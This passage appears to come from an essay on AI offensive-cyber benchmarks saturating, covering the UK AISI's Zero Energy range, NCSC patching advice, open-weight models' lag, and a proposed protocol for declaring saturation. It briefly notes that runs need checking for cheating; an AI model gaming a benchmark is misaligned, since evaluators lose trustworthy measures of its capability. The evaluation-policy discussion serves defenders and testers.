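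Zero Energy is the best example of a solved test leading directly to public advice. On the same day as AISI's announcement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped design the range, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC told organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It is too early to know how many organisations will follow the advice.

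Software makers were already finding and fixing weaknesses faster. Epoch AI counted serious weaknesses recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so money may explain much of that rise. By October the maintainers of the Linux kernel were repairing more than a thousand weaknesses in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

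The defenders' head start was short. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that repairs had risen but attacks had not. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

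Saturation has nearly always been followed by a harder test. CyberGym's team built CyberGym-E2E, AISI built Zero Energy, and OpenAI made its private version of ExploitBench. Some of these tests filled only part of the gap. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and people or programs responding to attacks. Zero Energy has better security than its predecessor, but neither people nor programs respond to attacks on it.

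Among governments, the UK has made the most public progress on testing, although AISI published its Zero Energy results only after all three models had been released. It has not yet tested models from other companies on the range. Axios reported in the summer that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. There seems to be no public account of whether they met the deadline. A classified process can safely include tasks that would be dangerous to publish, but defenders such as hospitals can't learn from the results if those are secret too. The UK's approach of keeping the range private and publishing the results is more useful to them.

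### Does saturation lead only to another benchmark?

Much of this record supports the objection that a solved benchmark mostly leads to another benchmark. Companies restricted models based on their own tests, software makers responded to new tools and money, and saturation most reliably led to more work for benchmark builders. It is also getting harder for them to keep up. Axios quotes Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as warning that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

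The usual reply is that knowing when a benchmark saturated is useful. In November 2025, for example, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not have measured this progress without a series of tests that models failed at first and later passed.

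A builder can use such a rate for planning. At one doubling every 4.7 months, capability roughly doubles during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. For the range to last another year after that, its tasks need to be about twelve times as demanding as what models can manage when work starts. Few builders aim that high, which helps explain why models solve new tests so soon.

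The date also helps defenders estimate when attackers will be able to download a model with the same ability and run it without restrictions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's finding that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. At that pace, downloadable models would match the Zero Energy result between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's announcement on 1 December. OpenAI had published results for GPT-6 Astra by 1 September, and counting from then moves the range to January to April, so defenders who waited for the official test would have lost three months of warning. AISI also cautions that its estimate may not predict how soon downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps.

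So the reply is right, provided that somebody records the date promptly, checks the runs for cheating and tells people who can act on it. A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still show when other models catch up with them. AISI, for example, used "The Last Ones" to compare downloadable models with closed ones, although the best closed models could already finish it.

The university group with 300 exploit-writing tasks could write down its plan before it publishes the first score. It might declare the benchmark saturated when leading models from two companies each solve at least 90% of the working tasks in audited runs and score within four points of each other. Four points is about the smallest gap that 280 private tasks can detect. The group would then give the national cyber agency a few days' notice before publishing the date of saturation and the cost per solve.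 After that, it would test the best downloadable models every three months. A funder should pay for those later runs at the start, because researchers get little credit for testing old models on an old benchmark.

Saturation would not be a reason to release the 280 private tasks, because a trailing company whose model solves a quarter of them could still gain a lot from training on them.
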